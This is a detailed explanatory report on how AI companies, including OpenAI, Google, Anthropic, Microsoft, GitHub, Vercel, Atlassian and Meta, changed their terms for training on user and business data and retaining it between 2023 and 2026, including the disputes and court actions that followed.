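Google Search followed a similar course in 2026. In June, Google was introducing a setting that controls whether activity in Search and Lens, its image search tool, trains Gemini (Smith, *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI*, 2026). On November 30, it added a way to refuse training and still keep Search, Maps and Shopping history (Google, *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). Changing Gemini's settings doesn't change those of other Google services, so people who want to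 keep both their chats and their searches out of Gemini's training have to check the settings for each.

### Does Gmail train Gemini?

Reports that Google trains Gemini on Gmail are disputed and have led to a lawsuit. The November 2025 change that Naidu recorded concerned Gemini Deep Research's access to Gmail, not training.

Google added the terms on training later, on March 27, 2026, when it revised its Gemini notice to disclose that it can use data from connected Google apps to improve its services, including by training generative models. The same applies to chats that users import from other companies' chatbots. If someone connects Gmail, leaves Keep Activity on and asks Gemini to summarise a message from a doctor, what Gemini takes from the message can become training data under that notice.

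This wording permits Google to train on some email content, and a user might not realise that asking for a summary brings the email under Gemini's terms. But the permission applies to information that Gemini obtains through a connection, and doesn't extend to an inbox the user has never connected. The wording also doesn't establish how much connected data Google has used for training.

### Copilot and Grok

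In May 2025, Microsoft's terms for Copilot had the same default as Google's for adults' conversations but, unlike Google's, excluded the contents of uploaded files.

Copilot still appeared in opt-out guides in September 2026. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, listed Copilot and Grok among chatbots that collect conversations to improve their responses, and explained how to opt out. A day later, Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, described training by default as standard at most major chatbots. These guides suggest that Microsoft's position had not changed much since 2025, but they are weak evidence for its exact terms, and both came out just before its updated consumer agreement took effect on September 30.

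Grok probably has a training opt-out too, even though Tao and colleagues found none in xAI's main policy. The subscriber who complained to Google said xAI lets users refuse training and keep their history, and James's guide also treats Grok as having an opt-out.

The Grok app's terms are also separate from those of the social network X. Tech.co's *Musk Sneaks in X AI Training Clause* reports that X's terms have allowed training on users' posts since November 2024. Refusing training on Grok conversations is therefore separate from keeping X posts out of a training set.

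### Which defaults moved?

The changes at OpenAI and Google are the best documented. The table shows the direction of each change, how the company announced it, and what users had to give up to refuse that use of their data.

| Date | Change | Direction | Notice | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | ChatGPT gains a training switch | More control | Blog post | Chat history |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT separates history from training | More control | Posts on X | No loss of history |
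| August 2025 | Google samples Gemini uploads for improvement | Wider use | Blog post | History and most connected apps |
| August 2025 | Gemini recordings get their own setting, off by default | Narrower use | Blog post and email | None |
| February 2026 | ChatGPT matches ads to chats on Free and Go | New use | Blog post 24 days earlier | Fewer messages on Free, or a dearer plan |
| March 2026 | Gemini's notice adds training on connected-app data | Wider permission | Revised notice | History and most connected apps |
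| November 2026 | Gemini separates history from training | More control, but longer storage with history off | Blog post | No loss of history |

The training defaults for ordinary text conversations in ChatGPT and Gemini did not change. ChatGPT's was on in January 2023 and is still on in December 2026. Gemini's was on for adults in March 2025 and was still on in November 2026. Copilot's was on by May 2025 and probably still is. There is too little evidence to tell whether Grok's default ever changed.

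Only the default for Gemini recordings clearly moved in users' favour. For other settings, Google and OpenAI improved the controls but didn't change the defaults. New uses of data also tended to be on by default, including Gemini's personalisation from past chats and OpenAI's marketing settings for free users.

ChatGPT's training default is among the most stable terms in the industry. Users who left the settings alone had their chats available for training in early 2023, and they still do. Opting out became much more practical once users could do so without losing their chat history, but they still have to know the setting exists and change it.

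## Why did Anthropic start training on consumer chats?

OpenAI and Google kept training on ordinary text chats by default and changed related settings, while Anthropic changed the default itself. Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on a Claude user's conversations only if the user had agreed, with a few exceptions. Since then, it has trained on them unless the user opts out.

### The earlier promise

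In its June 2024 launch announcement for the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic called privacy one of the "core constitutional principles" guiding its work and promised not to train its generative models on users' data "unless a user gives us explicit permission to do so". The software developer Willison (2024) copied the passage onto his blog that month, along with a sentence in which Anthropic said it had never yet trained those models on customers' or users' data. The current version of the announcement lacks that sentence and has a link to the updated consumer terms at the top. Anthropic may have removed the sentence because it was no longer true, but the announcement gives no date or reason for the edit.

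Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) made the same promise in more detail. It ruled out training on prompts and answers unless the company had flagged the conversation for safety review, the user had reported it (for example, by sending feedback), or the user had "explicitly opted in". Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, kept the same rule, as did Anthropic's help page on opting out of training.

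Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon under a reply was enough to trigger the feedback exception. Anthropic then stored the related conversation and could train on it after separating it from the user's account. The 2024 policy's table of legal grounds also listed prompts and answers among the data Anthropic could use to "de-identify personal data and train our AI models". The table probably covered only the training that the promise allowed, but it didn't mention the promise or its exceptions, so someone who read only the table could have misunderstood the default.

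### The announcement of August 28, 2025

The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, the company's coding tool, when used through those accounts. They excluded Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, even when accessed through Amazon or Google. Anthropic would train only on new chats and coding sessions, and on old ones that the user resumed.

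Anthropic also extended its retention period to five years for users who allowed training, and for any feedback they sent. Everyone else would stay on the existing 30-day period. That period started only when a user deleted a chat, so chats that were never deleted could already have been stored for much longer.

Some press coverage got the details wrong. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* said Anthropic would keep users' data for five years whether or not they opted out, which contradicts the announcement. It also said training on resumed chats would start on October 8, but the new terms took effect immediately for anyone who accepted them before then.

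### The consent screen

Existing users saw a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). It had a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a small switch that was already on, and a faint "Not now" button. It argues that the design encouraged people to agree without thinking, and that the instructions for changing the setting later were hard to find.

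Pressing "Accept" both accepted the new terms, which every user eventually had to do, and submitted whatever position the training switch was in. To refuse training, users therefore had to turn the switch off and then press "Accept", as BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* instructed. Someone who wanted to refuse might reasonably have pressed "Not now" instead, but this only postponed the decision. According to ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, users who wanted to keep using Claude had to choose by the deadline.

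The first deadline was September 28, 2025, and Anthropic later moved it to October 8. The company's announcement is still dated August 28 but now gives only the later deadline, so readers can't tell from it that the deadline changed. Anthropic's log of revisions, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists the ten-day extension as a "minor" update and doesn't explain it. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), an entry for Open Terms Archive, gives a third date, September 25, but the company's log and the press reports agree on September 28.

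### Opt-in or opt-out?

Anthropic announced the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used", and its current notice about model training still refers to users who have "opted into" training. Wheeler instead described the change as a move from an opt-in to an opt-out model.

The table shows what happened to existing users, depending on how they responded to the pop-up.

| What the user did | Result |
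|---|---|
| Pressed "Accept" and left the switch alone | Training on new and resumed chats |
| Turned the switch off and pressed "Accept" | No training, apart from feedback and flagged chats |
| Pressed "Not now" before the deadline | Decision postponed |
| Made no choice by the deadline | No further use of Claude until they chose |
| Never came back to Claude | No training on their old chats under the new rule |

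Wheeler's description fits the first two rows much better. Users who pressed the obvious button without changing anything agreed to training, and only those who objected had to take an extra step. In an opt-in design, the switch would have been off by default, or the screen would have offered two equally prominent answers. Tom's Guide reports that the switch was also on by default for people creating a new account, so the setting is unlikely to have been a quirk of the pop-up.

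The last three rows give some support to Anthropic's version. The company didn't treat silence as agreement, and existing users had to press a button before it could train on their chats. The Decoder's article says that anyone who didn't actively opt out by the deadline would be allowing training, which is slightly inaccurate because users who had ignored the pop-up until then still had to make a choice.

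Anthropic's consumer terms allow training "unless you opt out", and ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, quotes the same words from the privacy policy. This settles most of the disagreement, because the arrangement can accurately be called "opt-out with a compulsory screen" but not "opt-in".

The Decoder also argues that the screen fell short of the GDPR, under which a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. That objection applies only if Anthropic needed consent. Wheeler notes that the revised policy cites a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI has a positive effect on society, and a company relying on legitimate interests has to meet a different test. That would weaken The Decoder's argument, but it also makes it odder for Anthropic to say that its users opted in.

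### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that chats and coding sessions would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. heise online's *Opt-out required* reports the company's explanation that real conversations provide information about which answers people find useful and accurate, particularly in programming. This is plausible, because when a programmer pastes in an error message and asks Claude to try again, the conversation contains evidence that the first answer failed. An AI developer would struggle to get that evidence from a web page.

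The second reason was safety. Anthropic said the data would help its systems detect harmful content such as scams and abuse, and make them less likely to flag harmless conversations. This doesn't explain the whole change, because the old policy already allowed the company to train safety models on flagged chats. Ordinary chats could still help, since a system needs many examples of harmless conversations to learn to recognise them. But Anthropic could have asked to use ordinary chats for safety alone. Instead it used one setting for both safety and general model improvement, so users who wanted to contribute their chats to safety work also had to let them train future Claude models.

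Anthropic justified the five-year retention period by citing how long models take to develop. According to heise online, the company said that development of models released in 2025 had begun 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over a longer period would make models' behaviour more predictable. Thirty days would clearly be too short for such a project, but five years is long enough for two or three. The case for five years specifically therefore depends on the claim about consistency, which is harder for outsiders to assess.

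### The critics' explanation

Critics mostly attributed the change to competition. heise online cited intense competition in the AI market and noted that Anthropic had until then set itself apart by not training on these chats. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, grouped the change with other companies' use of conversations to improve their models and win market share. EMARKETER, a market research firm, raised the possibility that sources of training data were running out.

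The competition explanation is almost the same as Anthropic's first reason, since a company that makes a better coding model will usually sell more subscriptions. OpenAI had been training on its users' chats since 2022. Anthropic must have known that changing its policy would give up an advantage with customers who cared about privacy, which is some evidence that it expected the data to be valuable. One commenter on the MacRumors article called the old policy the main reason many ChatGPT users had switched to Claude, though that is only one person's impression.

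A shortage of training text is a weaker explanation. If Anthropic had mainly needed more text, its old conversations would have been an obvious source, but it didn't use the dormant ones. It may have had legal reasons for that, though, given the FTC's warning about retroactive changes. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement why it made the change in August 2025 rather than a year earlier. Internal documents or a comparison of models trained with and without the chats might show why, but the company doesn't appear to have published either.

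### What limited the change

Anthropic published an announcement, emailed its users and showed them a pop-up that they couldn't keep dismissing, so the Stanford article's description of this as a "quiet change" isn't fair. Users had a month to decide, and then another ten days. OpenAI gave much less notice of its April 2024 change to ChatGPT's training controls, although that change favoured users and so needed less warning.

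The most important limit was that Anthropic excluded dormant chats from training. A person who had told Claude about an illness in 2024, when Anthropic promised to get explicit permission before training on chats, could keep that conversation out by not reopening it, even with the training switch on. According to Anthropic's help page, the data it may use includes "the entire related conversation", so asking one new question there would probably have brought the older messages into training too.

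According to the help page, Anthropic also doesn't train on incognito chats, even when the switch is on. It excludes the raw contents of services that a user connects to Claude, such as Google Drive, unless somebody copies them into the conversation. By contrast, Google's rule for Gemini has allowed training on data from connected apps since March 2026. Anthropic does include data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool, in training.

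The change also widened the exception for flagged chats, which got less attention. The old exception covered only enforcement of the usage policy. Under the new consumer terms, even after a user opts out, Anthropic "will use" flagged material for training to detect harmful content, enforce its policies "or advance our safety research". Safety research could cover a lot more than enforcement. Anthropic didn't mention the new wording in its log of changes. Its help page *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* includes safety research, but its page on whether it trains on users' data still describes the older, narrower exception.

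### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic revised its privacy policy twice in 2026 without changing the training default. The January revision added a link to a separate policy on health data and reorganised some regional notices. The July revision applied only to consumer accounts. It described the data involved when Claude carries out longer tasks or works with other companies' apps, and the information Anthropic may request to confirm a user's age or identity. Clubic's *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude* (2026) highlighted the policy's first mention of biometric data, which the company would collect only with consent.

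That June, a new retention rule applied to business customers with zero data retention who wanted to use a new group of models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* confirms that the rule didn't affect consumer plans. In late September, James still included Claude in a guide to opting out.

In its summary of the July revision, Anthropic wrote that "our commitments haven't" changed, and cited users' control over whether it trains on their conversations as one example. Users have had that control since the switch appeared. But in 2024 Anthropic had made the stronger promise that it wouldn't train on those conversations without the user's explicit permission.

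Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the share of users who turned the training switch off. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because some of the people who left the switch on wanted to help and others never noticed it. A better test, which Anthropic could easily run, would be to show some new users the same screen with the switch off and count how many turn it on. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the agreement came from the switch being on by default.

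## Have promises to business customers held?

Promises not to train on business customers' data have generally lasted better than promises to consumers, and Anthropic left its business products out of the 2025 change. OpenAI's promise dates from March 1, 2023, when *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* announced that the company would stop using data sent through its API for "service improvements (including model training)" unless the customer opted in. Until then, OpenAI could use that data unless the developer had opted out. The company also introduced a default retention period of 30 days.

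OpenAI presented both changes as responses to six months of feedback from API customers. TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* described them as an attempt to address criticism from developers and users. From that day, OpenAI applied opposite training rules to data from developers and data from ChatGPT users.

The new rule applied only to data sent from March 1. Gizmodo (2023) quotes OpenAI's statement that earlier data "may have been used for improvement" if the customer hadn't opted out.

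### The promise since 2023

OpenAI's published promise has stayed the same. In its API documentation as of November 2026, OpenAI still says that it has not trained on API data without an opt-in since March 1, 2023. ConductAtlas (2026) detected an edit to the API data policy in July, but the edit did not change the opt-in rule.

The words "by default" allow training if a customer agrees, and agreeing can take very little effort. OpenAI lists sending feedback in its Playground, a web page where developers try out models, as one way for API customers to share data for training. An employee at a customer company could probably do this without the company's legal department knowing.

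Anthropic went further in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, writing that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". It made a similar claim about consumers' data in 2024, but that claim has since disappeared. Anthropic could be held to its factual claim about past training on enterprise data, while its promise about future training is only as strong as the contracts behind it.

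The evidence on Google and Microsoft is thinner. King and colleagues found in 2025 that both companies typically excluded business customers' data from training. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also exempted its business plans when it began training on other users' data in 2026. That is some evidence that Microsoft has kept its promise. The 2025 finding shows Google's position only at that time.

There doesn't appear to be a documented case of OpenAI or Anthropic training on business data against these terms. But outsiders can't inspect the training sets, so this conclusion rests mainly on the companies' own documents. OpenAI (2026) reports completing a SOC 2 audit, a standard review of a supplier's controls, which covered security and confidentiality. Auditors can confirm that access controls work without checking what data a model was trained on.

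### Zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, as a US court order did in 2025. Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of those logs.

OpenAI has to approve customers for this arrangement and may impose additional requirements. Anthropic's customers have to ask its sales team, and approval for one organisation doesn't extend to others under the same account. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't offer the arrangement on any consumer plan or for the ordinary chat interface in Claude Team or Claude Enterprise, although some Enterprise customers can get it for Claude Code. Anthropic can therefore store a Claude Enterprise customer's chats even when they are excluded from training.

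Providers also keep some data under zero data retention, despite the name. Suppose a hospital with this arrangement sends the text of a patient's record through Anthropic's API for a summary. Anthropic doesn't store the record or the summary after responding. But if the hospital uploads the same record through the separate Files API, Anthropic keeps it until somebody deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the hospital has set. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block features that the arrangement doesn't cover. It may also keep flagged content, as it does with consumers' chats, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

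### The 2026 dispute over retention

The clearest retreat from a business promise came on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to find one that gets past the model's safeguards, and a system that discards each request immediately can't connect them.

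Existing arrangements continued for older models, and customers could turn on retention for a single workspace. Anthropic's staff could read conversations only if its systems had flagged them for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. But a bank whose rules prohibited outside storage couldn't use the new models.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on August 19, 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to accept retention. It also previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the content.

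The following month, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. It also restored zero data retention on two of the affected models for eligible customers until the system was ready. By November 25 the system was in public beta. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, where software checks them and sends any alerts to the customer's security team. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and the companies don't use them to train models or classifiers. Customers pay for the storage.

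Anthropic still requires customers who don't use the new system to accept 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, unless it expressly authorises an exception. OpenAI's position is also less firm than its August post suggests. In its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. In some of those cases, its staff may read flagged content to investigate or prevent severe risks.

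### Why business terms are harder to change

Anthropic changed course within about three months, which shows how much bargaining power large customers have. The company says it consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It is hard to tell how much their objections mattered and how much OpenAI's competing offer did, but both put pressure on Anthropic because large customers could take a lot of money elsewhere.

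Separately negotiated contracts matter too, because a provider can't change them all by posting a new page. Even the published prices in Anthropic's *Commercial terms* apply "unless otherwise agreed by the parties".

Most business contracts also include a data processing agreement, which sets out how a supplier may handle personal data on the customer's behalf. Under the GDPR, such a supplier, called a processor, may use the data only on the customer's documented instructions. The agreement must also let the customer check compliance, including through audits. Anthropic is the processor for data that customers send directly to its API. Training its own models on that data would serve Anthropic's own purposes, so the customer's instructions would have to allow it.

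The risk of paying damages also deters providers from breaking these promises. A law firm whose clients' documents ended up in a training set could lose those clients and face claims from them. The liability cap in its contract would limit how much it could recover from the provider, though larger customers can often negotiate that cap.

Buyers also have a reason to reject looser terms during procurement, when they vet suppliers before signing. Companies told Anthropic that adding a supplier that stores their data means notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts. Zed, which makes a code editor, cited the baselines that procurement teams expect when it rewrote its terms in March 2026. It trains on users' data only if they opt in.

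Small businesses benefit less from these protections because they usually accept standard terms. A data processing agreement doesn't guarantee that a provider won't train on their content. Vercel's *Terms of Service* incorporate one but also allow the company to train on the content of customers on its free plan.

### Work tools on cheaper plans

Zoom, Slack and Adobe had already faced complaints about AI clauses in their terms. In 2026, three more suppliers of work tools began training on some customers' data by default. At all three, whether the default applied depended on the customer's plan.

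GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a coding assistant called GitHub Copilot that suggests code as a programmer types. It is separate from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on data from individuals on the Free plan and the paid Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. According to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), GitHub made the announcement on March 25, giving users 30 days' notice, and had previously said it didn't train on data from any plan.

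The data includes what users type, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the project's structure and the suggestions users accept. GitHub may share it with Microsoft and its other affiliates, but not with outside AI developers. Users can opt out in the "Privacy" section of their settings and keep all of Copilot's features. GitHub also kept the opt-out for users who had already refused to let it collect data for product improvement. heise's *Only with opt-out* says that students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt, as are people who had objected to "public code matching". GitHub's announcement doesn't mention the "public code matching" setting, so people relying on it should check whether they are opted out.

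Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, made a similar change for its free Hobby plan and for trials of its paid Pro plan. Vercel's *Updates to Terms of Service* (2026) gave customers until March 31 to opt out before the company used or shared any of their data. Opting out later would affect only future use. The data includes customers' code, their chats with Vercel's AI agent, records of builds and errors, and aggregate traffic figures. Vercel may share this data with outside AI companies for training, which GitHub has ruled out. Vercel says it first removes personal information, passwords for other services and similar details.

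Vercel customers can opt out of model training under "Data Preferences" in their team settings, and a team can also exclude individual projects. But customers on the Hobby and Pro plans can't stop Vercel from using their data to improve its products in other ways.

Atlassian's change affected ordinary business use the most. Its products include Jira, which teams use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Atlassian had used each organisation's content to improve that organisation's own experience. On August 17, it began using this content to improve its products for all customers, including by training models. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* describes a gradual rollout of the new settings from April 16 to May 19, followed by 90 days for customers to review them.

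Atlassian divides the data into two types. In-app data is what people write, such as the text of a Confluence page or the comments on a Jira task. Metadata includes statistics about that content, such as how complex a page is, but also phrases that many customers use in searches and in conversations with Atlassian's AI assistant. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* gives "vacation policy" as an example. The company removes names and email addresses from both types, combines the data across customers, and leaves out rare phrases that might identify a customer.

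| Company | Training on by default | Off by default or excluded | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro, Pro+ | Business and Enterprise | Everyone affected |
| Vercel | Hobby and trial Pro | Paid Pro (off) and Enterprise (excluded) | Everyone affected |
| Atlassian, in-app data | Free and Standard | Premium and Enterprise | All plans |
| Atlassian, metadata | All four plans | None of the four plans | Enterprise only |

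Atlassian also excludes government bodies and some customers with strict legal requirements, such as those that handle US health records. At other organisations, only an administrator can change the settings, so an employee who objects has to persuade the employer.

Atlassian's terms are better than those of the big chatbots in one respect. When an organisation opts out, Atlassian promises to delete that organisation's in-app data from the relevant datasets within 30 days and its metadata within 90, and to retrain any models that it trained on the data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer this to ChatGPT or Claude users.

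### One file on two plans

Suppose a developer at a small payroll company is working on a file called "overtime" in a private GitHub project. The developer types a comment saying that public holidays count double, and Copilot suggests the code.

On a personal Pro plan with the default settings, GitHub may train on the comment, the nearby code, the file name and any suggestion the developer accepts. This applies even if the project is private, because GitHub excludes private projects only "at rest", meaning while they are stored, and Copilot has to process part of the file to make a suggestion. If the developer turns training off, GitHub still processes the same code but can't train on it.

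On the company's Copilot Business plan, GitHub receives the same code and returns the same kind of suggestion, but doesn't use the exchange for training. The developer doesn't have to change anything.

The protection is less clear for a developer who uses a personal plan on a company project. GitHub excludes data from "enterprise-owned repositories", so a large company's code may be protected even if an employee uses a personal plan. The announcement doesn't define that term, so a company with an ordinary GitHub account may not be covered. Employers can also set their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows personal plans for university code only if the user has turned training off and obtained written approval.

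Other tools may treat the same file differently. If the company tests Vercel on a trial of the Pro plan, Vercel may train on the code and share it with outside AI companies unless the company opts out. Once the company pays for Pro, training is off by default. If the developer then uses Jira to describe a bug in the overtime calculation, and the company has Atlassian's Standard plan, Atlassian may use the description until an administrator opts out. Even if the company bought Copilot Business to protect this code, it could still expose part of it through Vercel and Atlassian.

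### Do customers now have to pay for privacy?

Honicon, a small website, complained that Atlassian's terms amount to "data protection as a premium feature". It argued that a law firm on the Standard plan may have far more sensitive data than a large corporation on Enterprise.

Most of these products don't require customers to pay to opt out of training. People on GitHub's free plan and Vercel's Hobby plan can refuse it for free without losing features. Paying also doesn't guarantee a better default, since training is on by default for Copilot Pro+, ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max. The default usually depends on whether the customer has a business plan, though business plans normally cost money too.

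The companies' replies are partly convincing. GitHub argues that its approach matches "established industry practices" and that real coding sessions improve its models for everyone. It reports that training on Microsoft employees' sessions led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. This supports its claim that the data is useful, but it doesn't explain why training should be on by default. Vercel stresses that taking part is optional. Its terms also restrict the Hobby plan to personal or non-commercial use, so a business shouldn't be on it, but that doesn't help a business trying out Pro.

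Atlassian says every customer can refuse to contribute in-app data, correcting the claim in The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* that only the highest-paying customers could opt out. The headline is also wrong to exempt those customers, because Atlassian collects metadata from its top-paying Enterprise customers unless they refuse.

But The Stack's complaint about metadata is justified. Atlassian argues that metadata is safe to use because it has removed identifying details and combined the data across customers. That reasoning should apply equally to a small law firm and a large bank, yet Atlassian lets only Enterprise customers refuse, presumably because they would otherwise object or leave. If an Enterprise customer moves to a cheaper plan, Atlassian gives it 30 days' notice and then begins using its metadata, with no way to refuse.

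## When have companies withdrawn or softened a change?

GitHub, Vercel and Atlassian went ahead with the changes they announced in 2026. A few other companies have at least partly backed down after people objected. The largest dispute began in October 2026, when Meta published terms that would let it collect content from its business customers' websites.

### What Meta proposed

Meta's commercial terms cover anyone who uses its products for business, including advertisers, newspapers with Facebook pages and shops that answer customers on WhatsApp. Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, reports that the version in force, dated March 6, 2024, had no clause on crawling (using software to visit web pages automatically and collect their contents). Separate terms for advertisers, dated August 2025, let Meta crawl only the advertisers' own sites.

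The new terms, due to take effect on October 30, would have extended the permission to every business account. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the central clauses. Meta, or anyone acting for it, could "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" web pages associated with a customer's products or services. It could use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" Meta's products. Meta's general terms of service list "AI at Meta" among those products. Customers couldn't opt out, and Meta told those who disagreed to stop using its products commercially.

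The terms also let Meta "create test credentials" to reach pages. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said this would technically allow the company to "sign up as a fake user" on a news site that requires registration. Meta declined to say whether it would use such accounts to get past paywalls.

Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, consulted three legal experts, including Grimmelmann, for its October 15 report, the first on the terms. Almost every news organisation has a business account with Meta, and Grimmelmann read the clause as permission to train AI on anything those organisations publish online. Benjamin Sobel of the University of Wisconsin compared it to tying, the competition-law term for selling one product only to customers who also accept another. Matt Topic, a media lawyer, wasn't sure a court would enforce the clause but thought publishers should assume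 it would.

### Was Meta planning to train on news sites?

Meta changed the text the next day. Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, reports that Meta deleted the word "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". Bot Mutiny dates the change to October 17 and says Meta removed the whole sentence. Nieman Lab's account is probably right, since its reporters followed the terms from the start. Manic (2026), in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, also describes an edit that removed "train" and kept "develop".

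The edit restricted Meta less than it seemed to. Companies develop many advertising tools by training models, so Meta could have argued that the remaining words still covered training for those tools. The restriction to business products mattered more, because it made the terms much harder to use as permission for Meta's general chatbot. But Meta could still have crawled the same sites. In *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, Heer (2026) quotes Nieman Lab's report that the new version allowed "broad scraping of websites", and doubts that Meta's assurances about how it would use the permission are worth much.

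Meta said the terms had only ever applied to its advertising and business products. It said it had combined crawling clauses from several older documents and that its use of crawlers wouldn't change. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, wrote that the aim was to get accurate information about products for sale on other websites, "not about scraping news sites". The Associated Press quotes him in a report republished as The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

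Some of this is convincing. The 2025 advertising terms did contain a crawling clause, and a company that shows adverts for shoes needs to know their current price. But moving old clauses into one document doesn't explain why businesses that had never bought an advert would now be covered. Stone's assurance was also about what Meta did, while the critics worried about what the contract would let it do later. Meta may well have had no plan to train on news sites, but the permission it drafted was broad enough for a later management to do so.

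Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that by putting the clause in its terms, Meta was implicitly accepting that it needs permission to use creative works to develop its products. Technology companies often maintain that training on published material is fair use, which requires no permission under US copyright law. Pallante's argument has some force, but a company that expects to win on fair use might still want a contract in case it loses.

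### Publishers go to court

News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for American publishers, called Meta's scraping terms "outrageous and probably illegal" on October 16. British politicians and German publishers asked regulators to intervene the following week. According to Abu-Fadel's *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline* (2026), the international publishers' association WAN-IFRA and several European groups had joined the campaign by October 26. The head of the Alliance wanted a public answer from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

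By then, Meta had moved the start date from October 30 to November 20. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Meta delays scraping terms to Nov. 20 amid publisher pushback* that the company said it wanted more time to explain the changes to publishers and others. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) adds that the delay followed "active engagement" between Meta and CMA officials. The two explanations are compatible, but Meta's does not mention the CMA.

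On October 27, before the new date, the Norwegian newspaper group Amedia said that it and nine other media organisations, including the public broadcaster NRK, had asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the terms. EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026) reports ten applicants, while the Associated Press refers to 180 media companies. Both figures may be right, because groups like Amedia own many newspapers.

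The court granted a temporary injunction on October 28, according to the publishers' association Mediebedriftene in *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026). The association's chair said the court had agreed that Meta held a dominant position and that the terms were unreasonable. This is the winning side's summary of a provisional ruling, and the court has yet to assess the terms fully.

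On the same day, Stone promised "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders" before any change, and said Meta would postpone the terms again if the consultation ran past November 20. The CMA dates Meta's pause of the terms to that promise, but Meta's wording was conditional, so November 20 remained the official start date for another week.

A court in São Paulo issued the second injunction on November 3, at the request of three Brazilian associations representing newspapers, broadcasters and magazines. The order suspended the clause that made keeping an account depend on allowing data collection, according to Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*. The penalty for disobeying is 1 million reais a day, according to Gama (2026), in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, an article on the newspaper association's own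 site. The injunction is a precautionary measure rather than a final judgment (Jornal Económico, *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA*, 2026).

The Associated Press found no lawsuits over the terms in the United States. Pressure there came from trade groups and two senators, Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Marsha Blackburn, who each wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the terms.

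### The UK inquiry and the pause

The CMA opened a formal investigation on October 30, after complaints from groups including the News Media Association and the Movement for an Open Web. It will first assess whether Meta holds a dominant position in a UK market. If so, it will decide whether Meta abused that position by imposing unfair terms on businesses that depend on its services to reach customers.

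The CMA is investigating Meta under the Competition Act 1998, which allows it to impose temporary measures while it investigates. The UK has newer rules for large digital companies, but the CMA's powers under them are limited until it formally designates a company, and it hasn't designated Meta. Meta replied that it welcomed the chance to explain its approach (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*). The European Commission, which had also discussed the terms with Meta, welcomed the delay.

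On November 5, Meta took down the preview of the new terms and paused them indefinitely. The pause covers the commercial terms, the product catalogue terms, the advertising terms and the terms for generative AI in adverts. Meta promised a further update but gave no date.

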